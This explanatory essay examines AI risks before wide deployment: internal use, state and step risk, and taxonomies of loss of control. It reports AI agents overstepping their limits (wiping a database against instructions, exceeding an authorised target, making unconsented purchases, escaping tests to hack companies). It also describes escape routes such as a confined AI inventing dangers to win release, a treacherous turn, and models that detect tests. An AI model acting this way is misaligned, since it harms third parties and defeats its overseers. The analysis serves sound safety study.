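# Risks from AI systems before they are widely deployed and embedded in society

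## The stages between training a model and its everyday use

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, seldom release a new model to the public as soon as they finish training it. They test it, use it within the company and sometimes share it with chosen partners before releasing it to everyone, if they release it at all. During those weeks or months, the model can already do most of what it will do after release. It may be able to break into computers, manipulate people or help build its successor while only its developer and a few others can use it. The risks differ from those of a technology in general use because fewer people can misuse the model, but fewer can also see what it does, and those who run it often do so with fewer restraints.

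### What a model can do and what it can reach

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and work through a long task without a person approving every step. Its developer first runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching the outside world. The agent later works on the company's own network, and then on the systems of paying customers. The danger changes with these surroundings, even though the agent's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can be identical in all three places.

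The agent's capability is what it can do when it tries or is asked. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word for what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the right prompting and enough resources. If the agent can find an unknown flaw in a web server and write a program to exploit it, it has that capability even in the sandbox, where there is no real server to attack.

Propensity is what the agent tends to do when it has the choice. Suppose its task turns out to be impossible within the limits its users have set. One agent might stop and report the problem, while another equally skilled agent looks for a way round the limits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built an evaluation for this situation. *GPT-6 Astra*, published by OpenAI, reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time,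 and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A more capable model can therefore be less prone to misbehave. It is harder to tell how well Astra's result holds outside the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did.

An affordance is a means of affecting the world that the agent's surroundings offer it, such as an internet connection, a login, another AI system it can prompt, or a person who acts on its advice. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. In the sandbox the agent has hardly any affordances, so it can't use its skill at breaking into servers. On the company network it can reach the shared code, and the developer might let it read everything but require an engineer's approval for any change. An agent with permission to update a customer's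 records can't do so until someone connects it to them. It's more worrying when the agent is already connected and only an instruction forbids it to act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told not to make any changes.

The last term, deployment context, combines the environment an agent works in with the job it has there. The same coding agent, in the same office, might tidy the layout of a website or edit the program that trains the next model. A mistake on the website would be embarrassing, but one in the training program can carry over into the next model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* counts AI research and development as a high-stakes context, alongside the military and critical infrastructure, so a model can enter one of the riskiest settings while it is still inside the company that developed it.

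### From training to internal deployment

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass automated checks. During training, only research staff can use the model. The model takes no actions in pre-training, but in post-training a coding agent already runs code in practice environments. The safeguards are mostly data filters and the company's own security, and outsiders can see almost nothing of the process.

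Testing overlaps with training, since developers typically alternate between the two until the model meets their specifications. The model's users now include testers, some from outside the company, whose job is to make it misbehave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to look for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Testers often want a model without its restraints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public account of that model's abilities and safety tests, describes a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Safety at this stage therefore depends mostly on the sandbox, which may contain a model that refuses nothing and is working as hard as it can at a dangerous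 task as part of the test.

Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it, whether to the whole company or to a single team. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes this stage by its lower safeguards, its privileged access and the privileged work the model does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the access that customers and employees have. A customer reaches a model through a metered and logged interface with limited permissions. An employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, give it write access to experimental code or let it launch training runs. The company accepts weaker safeguards because it controls the environment and knows its users. That argument is reasonable for employees but much weaker for an agent that works for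 hours on its own, because a company can know its staff and still know little about the agent's propensities.

Anthropic had enough doubt about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to wide internal use. It had not done this for any earlier model. The review looked for signs of misalignment, which is when a system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The immediate worry was that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. After it passed, staff came to use it broadly, often with greater affordances and less frequent human involvement than earlier models.

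People outside the company learn about this stage mainly from the company itself. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. The European Union's rules apply less clearly to internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the two American laws call for summaries without the underlying test data and don't provide for independent verification.

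Some companies voluntarily let outsiders test their internal systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Such outside testing is unusual, and without it similar vulnerabilities probably go unnoticed.

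A company can also keep using a model internally after releasing it to the public, with wider access or fewer filters. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internally deployed models by the sensitive work they do, regardless of who else has access to them.

### From the first partners to everyday life

In a limited release, the developer gives the model to chosen outside partners but not to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. At this stage, a coding agent acts on systems its developer does not own. The developer now relies on contracts and its choice of partners as well as technical safeguards. Only a few organisations can use the model themselves, and everyone else relies on what they and the developer publish. This stage can be very short. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had launched Astra to a limited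 set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside programmers were to follow within days.

Public release makes a model available to anyone, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. A host can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, log use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model, including its trained refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Thousands of customers now decide what to connect the agent to, and therefore what it can act on. Outsiders also learn much more about the model through user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' comparisons. A developer can still offer a model in more than one form. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of the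 model's powerful capabilities.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability or product to more users, firms and countries. Other developers reach the same level independently, or get closer by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On these figures, a developer that keeps its model closed has less than a year before a comparable model is available for download, and the developer's safeguards do not apply to that model.

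AI also spreads unevenly between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies sometimes released new models late in Europe, or not at all. By this stage, nobody can see everything the technology does, though many people can see some part of it.

A system is societally embedded when institutions and daily life depend on it so much that it is hard to remove or change. The coding agent would be embedded if, for example, a bank's payment software consisted largely of code that the agent wrote and that the bank's staff couldn't maintain without it. The people exposed would then include the bank's customers, who may never have heard of the agent. Safety would increasingly depend on the bank's own audits, backups, and employees who still know how to do the work by hand. Outsiders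 could see the service and its failures, but not necessarily how much the service depends on the agent.

### How long the early stages last

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the usual example of a long gap between training and release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says its pre-training ended about seven months before release, and Delaney and colleagues say it was used internally for roughly six months. OpenAI later kept o1 secret for ten months. In August 2025, it had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the public would not get it for months.

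Other waits look much shorter. METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release, although OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The announcement extended access only to partners, not to the public.

These numbers measure different intervals. One starts at the end of pre-training, another when an outside tester gets access, and another when employees do. They are therefore a poor basis for inferring a trend, and people who know the industry give different accounts of how long companies have a model before releasing it. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems for months before the public sees them. Redwood Research says competition now pushes companies to release a model fairly soon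 after training and evaluation, so staff have little advance knowledge of what models can do.

Competition can also give a company a reason to delay release. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the newsletter writer Liberty (2026), quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. Sottiaux added that the productivity gain had brought some plans forward by six months. A manager's post two days after a launch is weak evidence of the size of the gain, but good evidence that people inside a leading company value exclusive use.

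Another reason not to release a model is fear that it is unsafe. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some employees of the two companies think their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Such a model could stay in internal deployment for as long as anyone uses it.

Still, AI in general is already widely used. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below a tenth.

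A new model starts with few users, but the rest already have the app and the subscription, and many firms have already connected an older model to their files and customers. A model that follows Astra's route goes from a few organisations to a very large public in days, with these affordances already in place.

Three questions remain about the period between when a system gains a dangerous capability and when it is widely deployed and embedded in society. The first is what marks the start and end of this period, since the stages overlap and different countries and firms reach them at different times. The second is what determines who is vulnerable during it, since the people exposed may have no access to the system and may not know it exists. The third is how much anyone can find out early, while the system has few users and the company that built it holds most of the evidence.

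## How the period has been defined

This transitional period is hard to define exactly because "dangerous", "widely deployed" and "embedded" are all matters of degree. Writers on AI risk have divided it by how long a danger lasts, whether anyone has deployed the system, how powerful the AI is, or how ready society is for it. Several were writing about human extinction and systems far more advanced than those of their day, but their distinctions are still useful for cases such as a coding agent that has spent six weeks on a company's network.

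### Time spent and steps taken

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, since an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and the total risk generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls step risk "transition risk", as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes.

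The arithmetic of a state risk is short. If the chance of disaster is *h* each week, the chance of a safe week is 1 − *h*, and the chance of *t* safe weeks in a row is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If an unreleased model had a 0.1% chance each week of causing a serious accident, the risk over six weeks would be 1 − 0.999^6, or about 0.6%. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. Over 26 weeks, roughly as long as OpenAI used GPT-4 internally, the risk would be about 2.6%. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, and the formula assumes that the weekly risk stays constant, which is doubtful when testers are removing faults while other staff are giving the model more access.

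Releasing the model adds a step risk, a chance *p* that the release goes badly. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)^*t*. Waiting until week 26 instead of week 6 adds about two percentage points of state risk, so waiting reduces the total risk only if the company uses the time to make the release safer. A release risk of 5% would have to fall to about 3% to offset the added state risk. There is therefore no general presumption for or against postponing a step, because the effect depends on what people do with the time.

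The case for hurrying also depends on whose survival counts. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. On that view there is little reason to hurry. But people alive today face a large state risk of their own, since nearly all of them will die within a century unless technology prevents it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes their standpoint and compares developing superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A Marginal Revolution blog post of the same name (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and then pause briefly before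 full deployment.

If developers pause after building a dangerous system, the pause falls inside the transitional period. Because the system already exists, the wait has its own state risk, which accumulates the longer the wait lasts. A plan to build the system quickly and be careful afterwards works only if that risk is small.

### Before and after deployment

A simpler way to divide the time is by whether the system has been deployed. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight categories, according to whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was someone's intention, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or changes the system made to itself. For example, a tester or janitor who sabotages unfinished code is an intentional cause before deployment. A cosmic ray that removes a running system's friendliness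 by flipping one bit is an environmental cause after deployment.

The table was still in use in 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a database and classification of AI risks, adopted it as the starting framework for sorting risks by cause, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

Yampolskiy dates a risk from when the system became dangerous, which can be long before it hurts anybody. A coding agent that picked up a habit of getting around restrictions during training became dangerous before deployment, even if it first causes damage a year after release. So the table can't be used to count the harm that happens while a system has few users. Yampolskiy also recognized that the division isn't always clear, since problems can enter at both stages and the difference between them is "very blurry" for an AI that keeps improving itself. For such systems, Yampolskiy thought it might make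 more sense to draw the line at the point where they surpass human intelligence.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives a better account of where the period ends. It focuses on "prepotent AI", meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop once it was in use. A prepotent AI deployment event happens when someone deploys a prepotent system or when a system already in use becomes prepotent, so it can happen years after the system's release.

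They then classify the events that would leave humanity unable to survive. They put a series of questions about the developers, and an event belongs to the first class that fits:

1. Uncoordinated development, in which no single team built the dangerous system. One group might deploy an AI that lacks some key ability, and another might publish an algorithm from which that AI acquires it.
2. Unrecognised prepotence, in which the team didn't realise how powerful the system was or would become.
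3. Unrecognised misalignment, in which the team knew about the power and wrongly thought the system's aims were compatible with human survival.
4. Involuntary deployment, in which the team knew about both dangers and the system went into use without its permission.
5. Voluntary deployment, in which the team let it happen, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

An AI system can be deployed without anyone on the team choosing to deploy it. An employee might release it by accident, hackers might steal the code, or soldiers might seize it. A running copy might also acquire the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it. Critch and Krueger add cases in which a system already in use later becomes deadly, either through interactions that the developers failed to control or because people have become less able to cope with it, for instance after a war. In the last case the AI needn't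 have changed, because how dangerous it is depends partly on how well people can defend themselves.

These questions concern extinction, but they also apply to smaller harms. If "prepotent" is replaced with "able to break into a hospital's network", it is sensible to ask whether the makers of an existing model knew it could do that and whether they decided who would get the model.

### Young AI

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, classify risks by the power of the AI and by who or what causes the catastrophe. They distinguish three ages of AI. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks and doesn't improve itself. Young AI is more capable than most humans but short of superintelligence. Mature AI has taken over the Earth. They regard Yampolskiy's table as a similar but less detailed matrix, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional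 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares the two schemes.

Young AI has up to four sub-stages, some of which may never occur. It starts as a seed AI, which begins to improve itself, probably with human help. The second sub-stage is the treacherous turn, when it rebels against its creators. It is then a jailed AI until it escapes their control onto the internet, and a hidden AI until it has the power to take over. These sub-stages could pass in anything from weeks to years.

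Young AI is distinguished by its limited ability, compared with what it could do later, and by strong time pressure, because its owners may switch it off and a rival AI may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that its final goals would hardly show at this stage. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips and one that wanted to help humanity would both have to survive and gather resources first, so they would behave in almost the same way, though the benevolent one might choose a less harmful route if that didn't endanger its success. If Turchin and Denkenberger are right, developers could learn little from a young AI's behaviour about what it would do once it was safe from them.

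Judging by how the scenarios fit together, they estimate that danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains global power. They leave the relative probability of the separate risks to future work. They also guess that about 100 teams are working towards AGI, all within two years of one another, so successes would come about seven days apart. A week might be too short for any one AI to gain a decisive lead, so several young AIs could exist at once.

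Within this dangerous period, they see little risk before an AI leaves its initial confinement, with the main exception being bad advice. They cite a story by Stanisław Lem in which people ask an AI to halt population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment, which together activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. The claim about confinement is reasonable for a system that can only answer questions, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a login, an internet connection and write access to the company's code. Such an agent has in practice left confinement, even though it hasn't been released.

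The idea is also hard to apply to present systems because "Young AI" combines a capability, roughly that of a very able human, with a propensity to fight for survival. A model could have the capability without the propensity. Turchin and Denkenberger list the danger of an AI that serves malevolent people, but their sub-stages follow the course of a rebellion, and an obedient model used by a criminal does not clearly fit any of them.

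### Training, deployment and diffusion

A later scheme has three stages, each with its own danger. A model can become misaligned during training, and people can misuse it during deployment. During diffusion, as the whole economy adopts it, systemic risks appear, such as wars that escalate faster than commanders can intervene or industries too automated for anyone to shut down. Competition increases the risks at every stage. A company in a hurry cuts its tests short, and a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

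The scheme is easy to remember and is probably sound as a rough guide to where most of each danger lies. It works badly for internal deployment, which has no stage of its own and can involve all three dangers before any customer has seen the model. A misaligned model can damage the company's systems, an employee can misuse it, and if the engineers have come to rely on it for most of their code, the company already has a small systemic problem.

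### A technological adolescence

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is about the maturity of society. It describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". The term "young AI" implies that the AI is immature, but the essay applies the idea to humanity, which it describes as about to receive enormous power when it is unclear whether our political and social systems are fit to handle it.

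Amodei defines the start of this period more exactly than its end. It starts with powerful AI, by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such an AI can use a computer in every way a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developer can run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says a national security adviser would fear that it might have hostile aims of its own, that terrorists might use it, that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power, that it might wreck the economy just by competing in it, and that the speed of change might itself be destabilising. The period ends when society has learned to manage these risks, but Amodei gives no test for when that has happened.

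Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, says the essay is as much a marketing message as a prophecy because its remedies suit Anthropic's market position, though Kahn doesn't accuse Amodei of insincerity. Amodei's word "inevitable" needs the most care. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that others would build it if one company stopped. This may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for the head of an AI company.

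### Three hard cases

Yampolskiy's classification could place the theft of an in-house model's weights either before or after deployment. It lists hackers who steal the code of an unfinished project among the pre-deployment dangers, but lists activists who free an unsafe system from its laboratory among the post-deployment dangers, even though nobody meant to deploy that system. Critch and Krueger's classes are clearer. Under their scheme, the model is deployed when the thieves run it. This counts as involuntary deployment if the developer knew the model was dangerous, and as unrecognised prepotence or misalignment if the developer had missed the danger.

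Either way, the developer's planned release date is irrelevant. The transitional period continues after the theft because the model still has very few users and the rest of the world is no better prepared, but the developer no longer controls how the period ends.

A model with open weights and few users raises a different problem. Suppose a small laboratory posts a capable model and a few hundred people download it. In the three-stage scheme, this public release counts as deployment, and diffusion has barely begun. The model has about as many users as one in limited release, but the laboratory didn't choose them and can't recall the weights. Any user could later connect the model to a tool that supplies an ability it lacked, much as in Critch and Krueger's example of the two groups. Measured by the number of users, the transitional period is far from over, but the laboratory can do little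 in the time that remains.

The third case is the most common. A company puts a new model behind a chatbot that a billion people already use, so access to the model expands overnight from staff and testers to all of the chatbot's users. It is hard to say whether this is early or late. The chatbot may well be embedded in society, but the new model isn't, because the company can restore the old one the next day and many users would hardly notice.

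### Two clocks

The period before wide deployment can be defined for AI as a whole or for a particular model. For AI as a whole, it depends on how far the technology has spread and how much people have come to depend on it, which changes over years. For a particular model, the period starts when the model gains a dangerous capability and lasts until it is in wide use and hard to remove. When a chatbot with a billion users gets a new model, AI is already widely used, but the new model's own period began only some weeks earlier, when only the company had it. On release day, the model moves much closer to wide use.

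Amodei writes in a footnote that even if powerful AI is only one or two years away technically, many of its consequences may take a few years longer. He can therefore expect AI to be more capable than everyone within one to two years, but to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Kahn reports a similar gap in programming. In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written almost all of its Claude Cowork tool, while AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses, even though they had access to similar models.

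The further the technology clock has advanced, the faster each model's clock can run after release, because the users and their connections are already in place. More of the preparation then has to happen before release, in stages that outsiders can hardly see.

If the period before wide deployment is defined separately for each model, a company can return a hosted model to that period by withdrawing it, but it can't do this with a model whose weights are openly available. If the period is defined for AI as a whole, nobody could return to it without persuading millions of people and firms to give up AI.

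### Past, present or recurring

Amodei argues that the period is only beginning. He has the better case if the test is how embedded AI is in society, since many institutions could still do without it and few people in much of the world use it at all. Judged by the technology alone, the period might be considered over, because capable language models are no longer limited to a few laboratories.

When the period is defined for individual models, it recurs. A new period begins when a model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, however many people use its predecessors. Most updates don't begin a new period. For example, a cheaper version of last year's model brings no new danger, and many people already know what it can do.

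This changes how state and step risks add up. At the invented weekly risk of 0.1%, a model that spends six weeks in internal use before release carries a risk of about 0.6%. A company that always has a new, unreleased model in internal use is exposed for 52 weeks a year, so its yearly risk is about 5%. Releasing each model sooner does not lower that figure if the next one immediately takes its place. Step risks also accumulate across releases. If ten releases each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, so the industry faces a continuing risk even though each model goes through the step only once.

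A serious objection to treating the period as recurring is that the transition that worried Bostrom, and Turchin and Denkenberger, in which an AI gains power that nobody can take back, happens at most once. A dozen uneventful releases of weaker models provide little evidence about the release that matters. Critch and Krueger similarly argue that society may usually learn from premature deployments but could not learn from one that caused human extinction. The rounds also differ from one another. Amodei thinks hidden faults from training are particularly likely to emerge as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, then widens sharply.

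The objection is a good reason not to be much reassured by a run of safe releases, but it doesn't show that there is only one transitional period. If a decisive system is ever built, a company will most likely use it internally for the first few weeks as its newest model, following whatever habits it formed with earlier models. The developers may not know that this model is different, a case Critch and Krueger call unrecognised prepotence.

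## Whether a system with few users can do great harm

The first weeks of internal use matter to the public only if a model with a few hundred users can seriously hurt people outside the company. Most products can't do this. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because it mainly endangers the people who will ride in it, and an unsold car is harmless. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that AI developers have borrowed this approach of testing before release, and that it doesn't fit AI because a system can endanger the public while its developer only uses it internally, or only stores its weights where thieves can reach them. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

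The general argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability exists before wide deployment.
2. Even then, the system has some channel to the world, such as a tool, a network or a person who reads what it writes.
3. That channel can be enough to do serious harm, or to gain further channels.
4. Safeguards and outside scrutiny are often weaker at this stage than after release.

Therefore, grave harm does not have to wait for deployment.

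All four premises are empirical. The conclusion is only that early harm is possible, and this would follow even without the premise about safeguards. Weak safeguards make early harm more likely and give it more time to grow before anyone notices. The strength of the argument depends mostly on how much harm counts as "serious" or "grave".

### Three sizes of harm

Public warnings about AI often conflate harms of very different sizes. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes two such warnings, made within days of each other in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei then wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Losing the internet would be a disaster, but people could probably rebuild it, whereas they could not recover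 from extinction. Evidence that one of these could happen may be no evidence for the other.

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. For example, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without consent. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people eventually manage it. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until staff can take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

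Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. Eight of those were bounded losses of control and four were strict. They put the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion. That is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion minimum cost at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event.

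A deviation can therefore be very serious for the people it hurts. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a $500 million attack on power stations would count as a national event under the US government's assessment but as a deviation on Apollo's scale. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. Their scale therefore can't distinguish an expensive accident that ends in an hour from one that does little financial damage but that nobody can end, such as a stray copy of a model running undetected on someone else's computers.

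### Capability before release

Releasing a model gives it more users and connections, but doesn't teach it to hack. Testers can check whether a model had a dangerous capability before its release by running the same tests before and after.

The best objection to this premise is that tests are a poor guide to what a system will do in the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its developers validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a physician who hasn't yet spotted the infection. A model that does well in hacking exercises might likewise do worse in real attacks.

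An AI agent that is too unreliable for a hospital to use could still be dangerous, because an intruder may need to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in a hundred, an agent that makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993). Real attempts are seldom independent, though. A server that resists one attack will often resist the next for the same reason, so the true chance could be much lower.

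More direct evidence came in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally escaped and hacked other companies (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*).

### Ways out of confinement

Turchin and Denkenberger saw little risk from a confined AI apart from bad advice, but they describe two ways it might get itself released. It could engineer a war so that its operators would free it to help them win, or it could invent an imminent danger and ask to be freed to prevent it. The second way requires only that the operators believe the AI, so confinement is only as reliable as their ability to check what it tells them.

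A developer can look for channels by listing a system's connections and logging what passes through them, but it will miss any security hole it doesn't know about. The agents involved in the 2026 break-ins started from what the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* called "supposedly secure internal environments".

Complete isolation isn't a realistic safeguard either, because a company gets no benefit from a model whose output nobody reads. Even a model that nobody runs can be stolen. METR notes that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company has the weights.

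### Power granted and power taken

Critics mostly attack the premise that a narrow channel can be enough for a system to do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and that deployment changes society slowly. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before their effect on productivity became visible, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

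These figures are good evidence about harms that come from using AI, such as lost jobs or dependence on a faulty product, but much weaker evidence about harms to people who never chose to use it. WannaCry and Petya, the ransomware epidemics of 2017, spread around the world without anyone choosing to adopt them. A model with few users could likewise write malicious software that reaches many people. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Programmers who had never heard of the model could have installed that code.

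Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI has to earn power. They expect organisations to demand good behaviour in minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before anyone let it run a factory.

This is often how organisations behave, and it should catch many crude failures. But an agent that breaks into a server gains power that nobody granted it. A developer may also trust its own model quickly, as when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use after a 24-hour review. And a deceptive model might behave well in minor tasks because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect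 it. Whether those methods work on the most capable models has to be tested, and the example of a paperclip-fetching robot whose misbehaviour is immediately obvious doesn't help settle the question.

Their essay also considers an agent that escapes from an obscure operator and copies itself. To protect against this, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model, such as hardened infrastructure, email filters and better ways of finding software flaws. The guide argues more generally that many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so the AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

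The answer depends mainly on whether a more skilled system can get past the external limits on it. Some limits don't depend on skill. For example, a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however clever the AI that designed the drug. Computer security largely does depend on skill, because a better hacker can break into more systems. An agent that improves at hacking can therefore gain new ways to act without anyone's permission. Testers could measure how far this goes by setting agents against well-defended systems, with the owners' consent, and recording how many they enter and how soon the defenders notice. If defenders using AI found and closed holes faster than the agents could use them, better hacking would give agents access only to badly defended systems.

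Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics are unusual. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out a setting in which a few users can give a system great power from the start.

Other replies are less conclusive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be different in kind from earlier ones. This is true, but such a technology could still do no harm until people use it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model of two rival firms in which the danger "comes from developing the technology, not from using it". As the firms scale up, they raise the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out the returns of both. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, they always stop eventually, though each would rather stop second.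 The model assumes that development is dangerous, so it can't be evidence for that, but it does show that slow adoption would give no protection if the assumption were true.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They still expect external bottlenecks to matter more. If they are wrong, the change would probably begin inside a developer, before the public had access to the improved system.

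### Safeguards before and after release

Early systems are safer in some ways. Their developer knows who is using them, can record everything they do and can switch off every copy. Public release gives criminals access and makes mistakes harder to reverse. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms by outside users, but objects that such testing does nothing about misuse by staff or about an agent that misbehaves during training. The premise that safeguards are weaker before release therefore describes developers' usual practice, and it could stop being true if that practice changed.

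In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and software, while practising cyberattacks in tests. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's public account acknowledges that monitors reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors, and they would probably have worked, but it was not running them during the tests.

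Some restrictions apply only when a model is released. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of releasing them. This did not restrain the attacker of Hugging Face, but it kept Hugging Face from using OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, so the company turned to Chinese ones.

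Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself hazardous, because testers have to let the model attempt an attack to learn whether it can carry one out. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the break-ins to a virus escaping from a laboratory and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who calls such tests "a spectacularly risky business".

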